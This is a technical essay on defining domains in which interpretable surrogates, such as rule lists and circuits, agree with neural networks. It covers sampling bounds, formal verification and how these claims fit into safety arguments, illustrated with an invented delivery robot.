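A one-input domain suits the investigation of a single event. If the robot once failed to brake, engineers would want to know what happened inside the network on the exact sensor readings it received then. This domain is too narrow for approving deliveries, since the robot will almost never receive the same readings again.

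### A dataset or a distribution

A full replacement model has no error terms and computes its own attention patterns, so researchers can run it on any prompt. It is also less exact, because a mistake in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, where the transcoders must handle activations unlike those in their training data. Ameisen and colleagues reported 50 percent agreement for this kind of model with their largest set of transcoders. Agreement rose with the number of features.

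Their domain was the filtered set of prompts described earlier, which the original model completed correctly but not too confidently. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies a similar filter before scoring explanations of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model. The filter keeps a prompt only if the model predicts the next word correctly with less than about 82 percent confidence, and the word is rare and has not appeared earlier in the prompt. The evaluation used 100 such prompts.

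These filters exclude easy words, which would raise the scores of even a poor surrogate. But they also limit what the results can support. Agreement on ordinary text, where many words are easy, could be considerably higher than 50 percent. Both filters also exclude every mistake the original model makes, and a safety reviewer may care about those most. No one could apply the filters in use, because checking whether the model's next word is correct requires already knowing the correct word. Selecting prompts that the original model gets right is less misleading than selecting prompts on which it and the surrogate agree, but readers still need to know about it.

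The 98.7 percent agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* comes from the smallest of four models, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. Anyone using that surrogate for another task has to measure agreement again.

Naming a dataset or distribution as the domain lets other people sample from it, repeat the comparison and estimate an error rate with ordinary statistics. But a user can rarely tell that a single prompt falls outside the distribution, because almost any sentence could have come from a large collection of web text. It is easier to tell whether a thousand new prompts, taken together, resemble those in the original data.

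### A region around a known input

A region is easier to check. If the domain is a box around one input, the user only has to compare each input value with an upper and a lower limit. The difficulty is choosing the size. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend trying a range of sizes. In one experiment, at each radius they fitted 500 linear surrogates, each to a fresh draw of 200 points, to see how much the explanation varied by chance.

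Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, instead search for the largest region in which a given surrogate holds. For a network f, a surrogate g and an input x₀, they look for the largest w such that

1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ

for every x whose values all lie within w of those of x₀. With θ = 0.75, this is a scoped claim with a tolerance of 0.25. Their program runs both models on a limited number of points in a box and accepts the box if every point passes. It then tries a larger box, or a smaller one after a failure, and finally returns the largest box it has accepted. The simplest version picks points at random, and a more elaborate one samples more heavily around the worst points found so far.

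How much to trust the answer depends on how much of the box the surrogate fails on. If it fails on a share q of the box, the chance that Q random points all miss the failures is at most e^(−qQ). With 1,000 points and failures in 1 percent of the box, this chance is less than 1 in 20,000. With failures in 0.1 percent of the box, it is about 37 percent. Nobody knows q in advance, and Dhurandhar and colleagues have to estimate the quantities in their guarantee from the sampled points.

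One test of the method uses a function for which the right answer is known. Near x₀ = 0, the function is the sum of its n inputs, and the surrogate is 0.75 times that sum. If the box extends a distance w each way from x₀ along every input, the two differ most at its corners, by 0.25nw, so the surrogate stays within the tolerance of 0.25 as long as w is at most 1/n. The box can extend 1 unit each way with one input, but only 0.0001 with 10,000 inputs. A surrogate for a network that takes images as input can therefore have a trust region too small to contain any other image of interest.

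The program usually came close to the right width, but not always. With 10 inputs and a budget of 10,000 points, one version returned an average half-width of 0.117, although the true limit is 0.1. A box that wide would have been certified even though it contained failures. Dhurandhar and colleagues say that results may vary between runs, and suggest averaging several runs or using more points.

If the network's output can't change by more than L per unit of distance, one can prove without sampling that the surrogate holds in a smaller region. A linear surrogate with coefficient vector a that matches the network exactly at x₀ stays within the tolerance d at every point closer to x₀ than d/(‖a‖ + L), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. For the test function with one input, this gives a radius of 0.25/(0.75 + 1), or about 0.14, much smaller than the true radius of 1.

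On real data, LIME's explanations typically held over wider boxes than those of SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. But SHAP usually matched the model exactly at x₀, while LIME did not. For one case in a credit dataset, LIME failed to meet the threshold even at x₀, so it had no trust region. Which method does better depends on the tolerance, so the user should choose the tolerance first.

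A trust region is a box drawn around inputs where the surrogate succeeds. The surrogate's makers can still fix the domain before seeing the test results if they use one set of points to find the box, write down its limits, and then test the surrogate on another set. They also need to check what the box contains, because a box around a street photograph consists mostly of the same photograph with random noise added and leaves out a photograph of the same street an hour later. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest drawing boxes in a compressed representation of the inputs instead, where nearby points might correspond to more natural variations.

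### Conditions described in words

Safety engineers more often describe a domain in words. In the car industry's standard vocabulary, a driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as weather, time of day and kinds of road. A small example is "dry pavement, daylight and speeds up to 2 metres per second". This kind of description relates directly to the hazard, and the people who schedule deliveries can understand it.

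The objection is that people and networks divide up the world differently. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for a 2024 conference on computer safety, argue that a network's own domain consists of arrays of numbers and need not follow any boundary that people would draw. They show street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path. In their view, a more detailed operational design domain and more training data will "plug a few more holes" but may also create false confidence. They would rather test the network to find out where it works, and then design safeguards for where it doesn't.

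This short paper has no experiments, and its authors say they are unsure how feasible the interrogation would be. Their examples show that networks can fail in scenes that people find unremarkable, but not how often this happens or whether anyone could find these failures in advance. The basic point is still hard to dispute, and it applies to surrogates in two ways. The region where the robot's network brakes correctly may differ from "dry pavement in daylight", and the region where the rule list matches the network may differ from both.

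The words also leave the set of inputs unclear. The network and the list receive only sensor values, and whether they agree on those values does not depend on what produced them. "Dry pavement in daylight" therefore means all the sensor values possible in those conditions, and nobody can write them all out. Some of these values can also occur on wet pavement. Others come from unusual dry scenes, such as sunlight glaring off a metal cover, where the list may never have matched the network.

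### Parameters, missing parameters and coverage

Aviation engineers have tried to bring the verbal description closer to the data. Kaakai and colleagues define a domain by a list of parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often different values occur. They also give each level of a system its own domain, so the domain of a machine-learning model can be smaller than that of the component containing it.

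Their example is a component used during takeoff, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few recordings of takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the model's domain starts at sea level, and the component has to handle lower altitudes some other way. A surrogate could have a smaller domain than its network for the same reason.

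The same example shows how a description can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation.

Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" when they fall inside an ODD only because the ODD omits a parameter. Glare from a metal cover would be novelty data for the robot, because it satisfies every listed condition on pavement, light and speed. Adding a parameter for surface reflection would put it outside the ODD. This partly answers Ryan and McDermid, since it lets engineers correct the description. But they must first notice that something is missing, and they may notice only when the network behaves unexpectedly.

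Even a domain defined by the right parameters can contain many combinations of conditions for which nobody has any data. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing so. Engineers merge related parameters, work out how the rest depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide each remaining parameter into ranges and count how many combinations of ranges contain at least one test case.

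Stefani and colleagues tried this on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the two are closest into 60. With 9 possible previous instructions, that makes 55,296,000 combinations. In their scenarios the other aircraft always flew level, so they replaced the 32 ranges for its vertical speed with one. They also ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000 combinations.

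Next they removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, and those in which they could not get close enough in the time left. They counted aircraft within 100 feet of each other in altitude as a near collision, and the maximum vertical speed was 3,200 feet per minute. With t seconds left, an encounter is therefore dangerous only if the difference in altitude is at most

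100 + (3,200/60)t feet.

This is about 633 feet at 10 seconds. From about 26 seconds on, it exceeds the ODD's 1,500-foot maximum, so the limit no longer excludes anything. These two steps left 76,416 combinations.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 percent. The low figure is not surprising, since nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, but it shows that a large dataset can still have large gaps. The program also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

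Stefani and colleagues point out that one test case is enough to make a combination count as covered, even if the system behaved incorrectly in it. They add that covering the inputs evenly does not mean covering the network's internal representations evenly, so Ryan and McDermid's worry remains. The largest reduction came from the two simplified variables, and the result does not apply to encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. If a surrogate matched the network after some previous instructions but not others, this coverage figure would not show it.

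The count grows quickly for the robot too. Four ranges of speed, five of brightness, ten of distance to the nearest object and six kinds of object give 1,200 combinations. Distinguishing five pavement surfaces raises this to 6,000. For a surrogate, the engineers would have to compare the list with the network in each combination, preferably many times.

### The output measure, the tolerance and the interventions

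A domain specifies the inputs on which a surrogate matches the original model, but not the measure used to compare them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that replacement models that do better on next-word predictions can do worse on MLP outputs. Predictions can also be compared in more than one way. Suppose the original gives "Paris" a probability of 51 percent and "Lyon" 49 percent, while the surrogate gives "Paris" 99 percent. The two models agree on the most likely word but differ widely in the probabilities, so a claim that they match on the same prompts can be true by the first measure and false by the second.

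*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out what a complete statement needs. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. Interpretability methods can produce similar results. In one demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict whether film reviews were positive from the activations of an untrained language model with random weights.

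The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a network. Researchers must choose a distribution μ of questions, a set E of admissible explanations and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average over questions q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

A question about a network can concern its ordinary output or its output under an intervention, such as setting a particular activation to zero. A claim about mechanism therefore needs a domain of interventions as well as a domain of inputs. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' tests support claims about the direction of an intervention's effect one layer later much better than claims about the size of its effect many layers later.

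Researchers using this scheme can choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this but asks them to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It also proves that narrowing the questions can't help to single out one explanation when at least one fits perfectly. In the earlier example, f(x) = |x|, the surrogates x and |x| both match f exactly between 0 and 1, but only |x| does between −1 and 1. A smaller domain makes it easier for a claim about outputs to be true, but leaves more rival mechanisms that fit equally well.

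Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* by matching the wording of claims to the evidence for them. They sort evidence into three levels. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together, interventional evidence shows that changing one changes the other, and counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If switching off a component makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, researchers may say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of harmful request.

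In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. That figure is rough because a language model made the initial judgements, with human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent. The study also treated hedged claims as if they had no hedge. It measured what readers might conclude, which is the relevant risk when someone else reuses a claim in a safety argument, rather than what the researchers meant.

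Joshi and colleagues end with a checklist where researchers state what they measured, which level of evidence they have and which alternatives they have not ruled out. The last item is a line to complete, "This applies to: (and not beyond)". Their sample answer limits a finding to one model and to subject-verb agreement in English, and excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks.

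### A scope statement for the robot

A complete statement for the invented robot could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Braking network version 3.1 with its current sensors; rule list version 1.0 |
| Purpose | To support the argument that the robot brakes when a person is in its path, for the approval of daytime deliveries |
| Output compared | The decision "brake" or "move", ten times a second |
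| Tolerance | No disagreements |
| Claim | The list and the network make the same decision on every set of sensor values that can occur under the conditions below |
| Speed | 0 to 2 metres per second, according to the wheel sensors |
| Light | Daylight, with at least 1,000 lux at the light sensor |
| Pavement | Dry; the robot's rain sensor and the nearest weather station have both recorded no rain for six hours |
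| Sensor health | The camera and the distance sensor have passed a self-test within the last minute |
| Interventions | None; the claim does not cover the network's reasons for braking, or its decisions after someone changes its weights or disconnects a sensor |
| Known gaps | Water from sprinklers and street cleaning; no recordings of metal covers in low sun |
| Date fixed | 3 March, before anyone compared the list with the network on the test recordings |

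The entry for speed is easy to apply because the wheel sensors measure speed. If their readings can be off by 0.1 metres per second, the engineers can set the robot's own limit at 1.9 metres per second.

The robot has no sensor that measures whether the pavement is dry, so the rain record is used as a substitute. Pavement in the sun may dry within an hour, so the six-hour rule will exclude many safe trips. Pavement in the shade may still be wet after six hours, and a sprinkler can wet it on a cloudless day. In those cases the robot would pass the membership test while standing on a surface that the claim doesn't cover. Defining the domain only as "dry" would hide this problem, because the definition would look precise but nobody could check it in use.

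The engineers could add a sensor that detects surface water, or inspect the route before each trip. They could also compare the list with the network on wet pavement and, if the two agree there, remove the dry-ground condition from the surrogate's domain. The robot might still need to stay off wet pavement because its wheels slip, but the engineers would no longer need to know whether the ground is dry to rely on the list.

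## Testing or proving agreement, inside a domain and over all inputs

According to the robot's scope statement, the rule list and the braking network make the same decision on every set of sensor values possible under the stated conditions. To support this claim, the engineers can compare the two models on a sample of inputs, which takes little computing but leaves most inputs untested. They can also try to prove agreement, either throughout a region or for every possible input. Proving agreement over a larger region usually takes more computing and limits how much simpler the surrogate can be than the network.

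### Tests on a sample

Suppose the engineers draw n situations at random from the robot's dry daytime trips and run both models on each. Let e be the true share of such situations in which the list and the network disagree. One random situation shows no disagreement with probability 1 − e, so n independent situations show none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of e at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

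(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Unless n is small, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 3,000 it is 0.000998, so after 3,000 tests without a disagreement, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the two models disagree in at most about 0.1 percent of these situations. The 95 percent describes the procedure, not this particular list of tests. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of 3,000 tests would show no disagreements.

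The robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 36 disagreements an hour. Lowering the bound to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 tests with no disagreements. A single disagreement in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. A disagreement inside the declared domain also refutes the scope statement, which allows none.

The formula assumes independent tests. At ten decisions a second, 3,000 consecutive decisions come from five minutes of one trip, and most are nearly identical. Taking one random moment from each of 3,000 trips would be much better. If the engineers change a rule after a failed test, they need 3,000 new situations, because they have fitted the list to the old ones.

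The bound also applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled, since e is a share of that distribution. If a person is in the robot's path in 1 of every 50 moments, about 60 of the 3,000 tests involve a person, and with 60 tests the formula gives a bound of 4.9 percent for those moments. The safety argument depends on these moments, so the engineers would do better to draw all 3,000 tests from them.

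More tests lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Even a disagreement rate of zero would not support an all-input claim, because the models could still disagree on inputs that never occur in the sampled distribution, as |x| and x do on negative numbers. Testing can prove agreement on all inputs only when there are few enough to test every one, as with the 16 inputs of the Boolean network described earlier. If the robot had only 20 sensor readings with 256 possible values each, there would be about 10⁴⁸ combinations to test.

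Tests are even weaker if someone has deliberately hidden behaviour in the network. Theorists proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find. A surrogate of such a network could omit that behaviour and still pass every test anyone is likely to run.

3,000 tests without a disagreement do not establish the robot's scope statement, because it covers every set of sensor values in the domain. The engineers can restate it as a claim about the rate of disagreement or try to prove it.

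### How a verifier proves a claim

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also distinguishes checking one input from checking a whole set. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given set. In practice, it searches for a counterexample, and it proves the property if it can show that none exists.

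Suppose a verifier must prove that f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x differ by at most 2.5 for x between −1 and 1. As a small network, f is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The verifier first bounds each part separately. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 2. Since g lies between −1 and 1, the difference f − g lies between −1 and 3. This does not prove the claim, because the upper bound exceeds 2.5. The bound is too loose because it allows for both ReLU terms being large at once, which cannot happen.

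The verifier then splits the domain at zero. For negative x, the first term is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so f − g lies between 0 and 2. For positive x, the same reasoning shows that f − g lies between −1 and 1. The difference never exceeds 2.5, which completes the proof. With a tolerance of 1, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x = −1.

Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may need a split of this kind, and each split can double the number of cases. Modern verifiers avoid many splits by computing tighter bounds, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

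A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers in which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Some problems have known answers and are included only to catch faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the tolerance may not hold for the network as it runs.

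### Circuits with a proof around each image

Hadad and colleagues used a leading verifier to find input-robust circuits, whose outputs stay within a tolerance of the network's throughout a set of inputs. In the main experiments, they fixed every excluded component at zero and used small regions around three images as the set. Each region, called a ball, contained every image whose pixel values were all within ε of the original's. For the three classification tasks, they compared the circuit's and the network's raw scores for the correct class.

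Standard verification problems concern one network, but this claim concerns two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network, using what they call a siamese encoding. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier checks how far apart their outputs can be.

To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing components one at a time, working back from the later layers. They kept a removal if the remaining circuit still passed a check. In the fast version, the circuit had to stay within the tolerance on the three images themselves. In the provable version, the verifier had to prove that it stayed within the tolerance throughout the three balls. They then used the verifier to test the circuits from the fast version on the same balls.

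| Task | Components in the network | Share of fast-version circuits that held throughout the balls | Average circuit size, fast / provable | Average time per provable circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
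| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the provable circuits held throughout the balls. The fast version took about 0.3 seconds or less per circuit on average. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases where the verifier ran out of time.

These results show that a circuit can match its network on three images and fail on nearly identical ones. They do not show how well denser sampling would work, because the fast version tested no other points in the balls. Circuits that had passed thousands of random tests inside each ball might have held much more often.

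The results also depend on the output measure. The researchers repeated the digit experiment with two other measures. Of the fast-version circuits, 73 percent held when the correct class only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, but only 6 percent held when all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's.

Larger balls made the provable circuits less useful as explanations because the circuits included more of the network. For the digits, a provable circuit contained an average of 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 28.8 at ε = 0.05. For the taxiing network, doubling ε from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average from 6.8 to 7.9 of 8 components. None of the digit circuits from the fast version held at the largest radius.

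In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues varied the excluded components instead of the images, letting these components take any values they would have in the full network on images inside the balls. Circuits found with the excluded components set to zero held in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the task, and circuits found with average values held in 33 to 63 percent. Circuits found by searching with a proof all held, and each took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. Anyone making a claim about a circuit therefore needs to state what happens to the rest of the network, as well as which inputs the claim covers.

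### What a small ball leaves out

A ball around a handwritten digit, like the box around a street photograph described earlier, contains only slightly altered copies of the same image. Moving the digit one pixel to the left puts it outside the ball. Hadad and colleagues chose only images that the network classified correctly or, in the taxiing task, images on which its error was small, so their proofs provide little information about the network's mistakes.

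Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, repeat an earlier criticism that such balls are not necessarily meaningful. Regions with a physical meaning can also be tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves classifiers for an indoor robot's camera images. The verifier has to show that the classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, and Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example distance.

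Another problem set in the competition avoids pixel-by-pixel regions, and it tests a surrogate directly. The source network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The surrogate is a collection of linear formulas, each with its own region and error margin. For each formula, the verifier has to show that

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

for every x in its region, where A and b define the formula and l and u are the limits of its margin. Here x is not an image. It consists of four numbers, which are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the error in its heading and two values that vary the surroundings. A second network turns these numbers into a camera image, and the steering network receives that image. One region can thus cover many different views of the taxiway. The proof still applies only to images that the second network can generate. If it never learned to draw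 a puddle, the proof does not cover puddles.

The robot's engineers could check each of their twelve rules with a verifier. For the rule to brake when an object is within 1.5 metres, the verifier would search for sensor values where the distance is below 1.5 metres, the speed is at most 2 metres per second, the light level is at least 1,000 lux and the network outputs "move". For later rules, the engineers would exclude inputs that an earlier rule already covers.

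The distance and speed limits are easy to write as inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "dry pavement" as a formula over camera pixels. If the engineers leave that condition out, the proof has to cover every possible camera image, including random noise. It would fail if the network output "move" on a single noisy image, even one that no camera would ever produce. The engineers could generate images from a few numbers, as in the aircraft problem, or use only small regions around recorded images. Either way, they would prove a narrower claim than the one in the scope statement and would have to rewrite the statement to match.

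### A guarantee about changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, described earlier, "certified" means that a circuit survives a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it, not that it agrees with the network. Anani and colleagues run their circuit search 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability p in each run. They keep a component if the estimated share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold t, and they derive the limit on changes from p and t.

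Suppose someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of the changed examples, so it sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower the share of runs that select a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above t is still selected in a majority of runs if

t − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5.

Anani and colleagues usually set p = 0.6 and t = 0.95 for images. The left side is then 0.55 with one change and 0.31 with two, so the guarantee covers only one change. Deleting 90 percent of the examples in each run would extend the guarantee to five changes but leave each search with much less data. On larger datasets, they reached limits of up to 59 changes. The shares are estimated from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee comes with 99.9 percent confidence.

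This method takes far less computation than verifying the network. Anani and colleagues reused calculations, so the 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as a single search, and they applied the method to GPT-2 small and to large image classifiers. The guarantee is useful because a circuit that changes when someone swaps one photograph is a poor basis for any claim. But a stable circuit can still disagree with its network, as these circuits did on the unusually hard photographs.

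### Proof over all inputs

An all-input claim is easiest to prove when both models are decision trees. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so a program can check, for every pair of leaves from the two trees, that they give the same answer wherever their boxes overlap. Vidal and Ferry note that this takes time polynomial in the size of the trees.

The born-again trees algorithm produces an exact surrogate for a tree ensemble, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on each answer, rather than a neural network. The algorithm works through the regions into which the ensemble divides the input space and builds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer in all of them. This supports a claim that the tree and the ensemble agree exactly on every input. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble. No known algorithm solves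 every case of either problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

The exact tree can also be much larger and harder to read than the model it explains. Suppose an ensemble returns the majority vote of 21 small trees, each testing a different yes-or-no condition. The ensemble has only 42 leaves. A single tree that matches it exactly has to keep testing conditions until one side has 11 votes. That can happen in 705,432 ways, and each needs its own leaf. With five small trees in the ensemble, the single tree would need only 20 leaves.

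Vidal and Ferry describe a method that shrinks a tree ensemble by dropping trees and reweighting the rest. It searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree, adds that input as a constraint, chooses new weights and repeats until no such input exists. Two versions from 2026 require agreement only on plausible inputs, and one of them further limits this to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. Limiting the domain lets these versions remove more trees because they don't have to preserve the ensemble's answers on implausible inputs.

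*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if each has one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. A single counterexample shows that two networks differ and can be checked quickly, but for these deeper networks no known method proves equivalence quickly in every case.

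*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives a procedure that always eventually determines whether two ReLU networks agree on a domain. Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, the procedure can split the domain until both networks are linear on each piece, then compare their formulas. It can also return the exact region where the networks differ by more than a chosen tolerance. For a surrogate that can be written as a ReLU network, this would directly give a declared domain, consisting of the inputs outside that region. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the guarantee that the procedure will finish is of little help with large networks.

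Verifiers can save a lot of work when the two networks are nearly the same. Teuber and colleagues compare a network with a pruned copy, which lacks some of the original's weights. Suppose a unit can take any value from 0 to 10 in both networks. A verifier that analyzes the networks separately has to allow for a difference of 10, even if the two values never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. Their tool, VeryDiff, therefore tracks the difference itself from layer to layer.

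On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved 150 claims of agreement within a tolerance, while the general verifier that Hadad and colleagues used proved 121. On networks for handwritten digits, the figures were 352 and 175. VeryDiff also found counterexamples to 153 of the aircraft claims, so about half of the aircraft claims it settled were false. The proofs cover only chosen regions of the input space. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the method as requiring two networks with the same structure apart from their weights, so it could compare a network with a pruned copy but not with a list of rules.

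The main obstacle to proving that a simplified network matches the original on all inputs is that the claim is usually false, which more computing power would not change. Teuber and colleagues write that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so it is typically impossible to prove that the pruned and original networks choose the same class across large parts of the input space. They propose a weaker claim, that the two networks choose the same class wherever the original's confidence is above a threshold. A user can check whether a new input meets that threshold by running the original network.

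VeryDiff proved 77 such claims, and the general verifier 18, for networks that classify particle collisions at CERN. The claims covered regions much larger than the usual small balls. Some of the guarantees were very narrow. For three networks, the proof covered only inputs on which the original network was at least 99.99999 percent confident.

Proofs about much larger models are possible when the two versions perform corresponding steps. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents Emerge, a system that checks whether a model's code still computes the same function after engineers rewrite it, for example to make it run faster. Emerge joins the two sequences of calculations into one graph, then applies rewrite rules, each of which equates two small calculations that always give the same result, until it has matched the final outputs. This works because both versions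 keep the full computation. A readable surrogate usually leaves out most of the network's calculations, so the rules have nothing to match.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual competition gives a rough idea of the current scale. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that 8 teams worked on 25 sets of problems. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools, and the largest network in the problem sets was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, from a set dating from 2022. The problems for this network ranged from changes to a single pixel value to small changes in all 150,528 values.

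A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool could answer the organisers' questions about it. Parameter counts can also mislead. One set has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and a special structure that makes them easier to verify. Another set contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Some are vision transformers, whose design resembles that of a language model. A separate set has two vision transformers that take whole images as input, with at most 76,000 parameters each. Their makers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The 7-billion-parameter language model in the box experiments described earlier is about 90,000 times as large as the larger of these two.

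Most of these problems concern a single network, but a claim that a surrogate agrees with its network concerns two models. The competition's standard language for writing problems could not express claims about more than one network until 2026. The new version can, so researchers can now write a claim of agreement in the same format as any other problem.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
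| n independent tests without a disagreement | On the sampled distribution, the models disagree on at most about 3/n of inputs, with 95 percent confidence | Running both models n times and collecting n independent inputs |
| Tests of every input in a finite set | The models agree on every input in the set | Feasible only for small sets |
| Proof over a region | The difference stays within the tolerance for every input in the region | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit in the main experiment by Hadad and colleagues, on networks with 8 to 72 components; larger regions led to larger circuits |
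| Certificate for changes to the dataset | The circuit's certified components survive a limited number of changes to the examples; no claim about agreement with the network | About 2.4 times one circuit search, according to Anani and colleagues |
| Proof over all inputs | The models agree on every possible input | Exponential computing time in the worst case; an exact surrogate may be far larger than the source model; impossible if the models differ anywhere |

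## What each kind of claim supports in a safety argument

Agreement between a surrogate and its network is only one step in a safety argument. To get from the twelve rules to a conclusion about deliveries, the robot's engineers need three premises:

1. Safety of the list: on every input in the declared domain where a person is in the robot's path, the rule list outputs "brake".
2. Agreement: on every input in the declared domain, the network makes the same decision as the list.
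3. Deployment: every input that the robot meets in use is in the declared domain.

If all three premises are true, the deployed network outputs "brake" whenever a person is in the robot's path. Reading the rules shows that the list is safe, and the scoped claim covers the network's agreement with it. Neither the rules nor the tests are evidence for or against the deployment premise, which depends on where the robot goes, what weather it operates in and whether anyone keeps it indoors on wet days.

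A proof that the rule list matches the network on every input means the engineers don't need to declare a domain where the two agree. They still need to know that the list is safe on every input the robot will meet. If they checked the rules only for speeds up to 2 metres per second, the network could match the list at 3 metres per second and still hit somebody. Extending the check to all speeds is easy with twelve rules, but might not be with a decision tree that has thousands of leaves.

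The unqualified claim "these twelve rules explain the braking network" specifies no domain that the robot could leave, so the deployment premise seems unnecessary. Without that premise, the argument is shorter and looks stronger, although the evidence is the same.

The engineers could also replace the agreement premise with the weaker claim that the network brakes whenever the list does. This is easier to satisfy and supports the same conclusion, because disagreement is dangerous only when the network fails to brake. Other parts of the safety case have to show that the sensors register a person and that the brakes work.

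### How often the two models may disagree in use

The robot will sometimes leave the domain, and tests can only put an upper bound on the rate of disagreement inside it. But the engineers can work out how much disagreement to expect.

Let D be the declared domain, P the distribution of test inputs, all of them in D, and Q the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs that the robot meets in use, with their frequencies. Let e be the disagreement rate under P, which the engineers estimate from their tests. Let w be the largest factor by which Q makes any input in D more frequent than P did, so that Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x in D. Finally, let A be the set of inputs on which the list and the network disagree. Then

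Q(A) = Q(A outside D) + Q(A inside D).

The engineers have no evidence about inputs outside D, so they assume that the models disagree on all of them. The first term is then at most Q(outside D). Inside D, each input in A is at most w times as frequent in use as in the tests. Together, these inputs made up a share e of the tests, so they make up at most w × e of the inputs in use. This gives

disagreement in use ≤ Q(outside D) + w × e.

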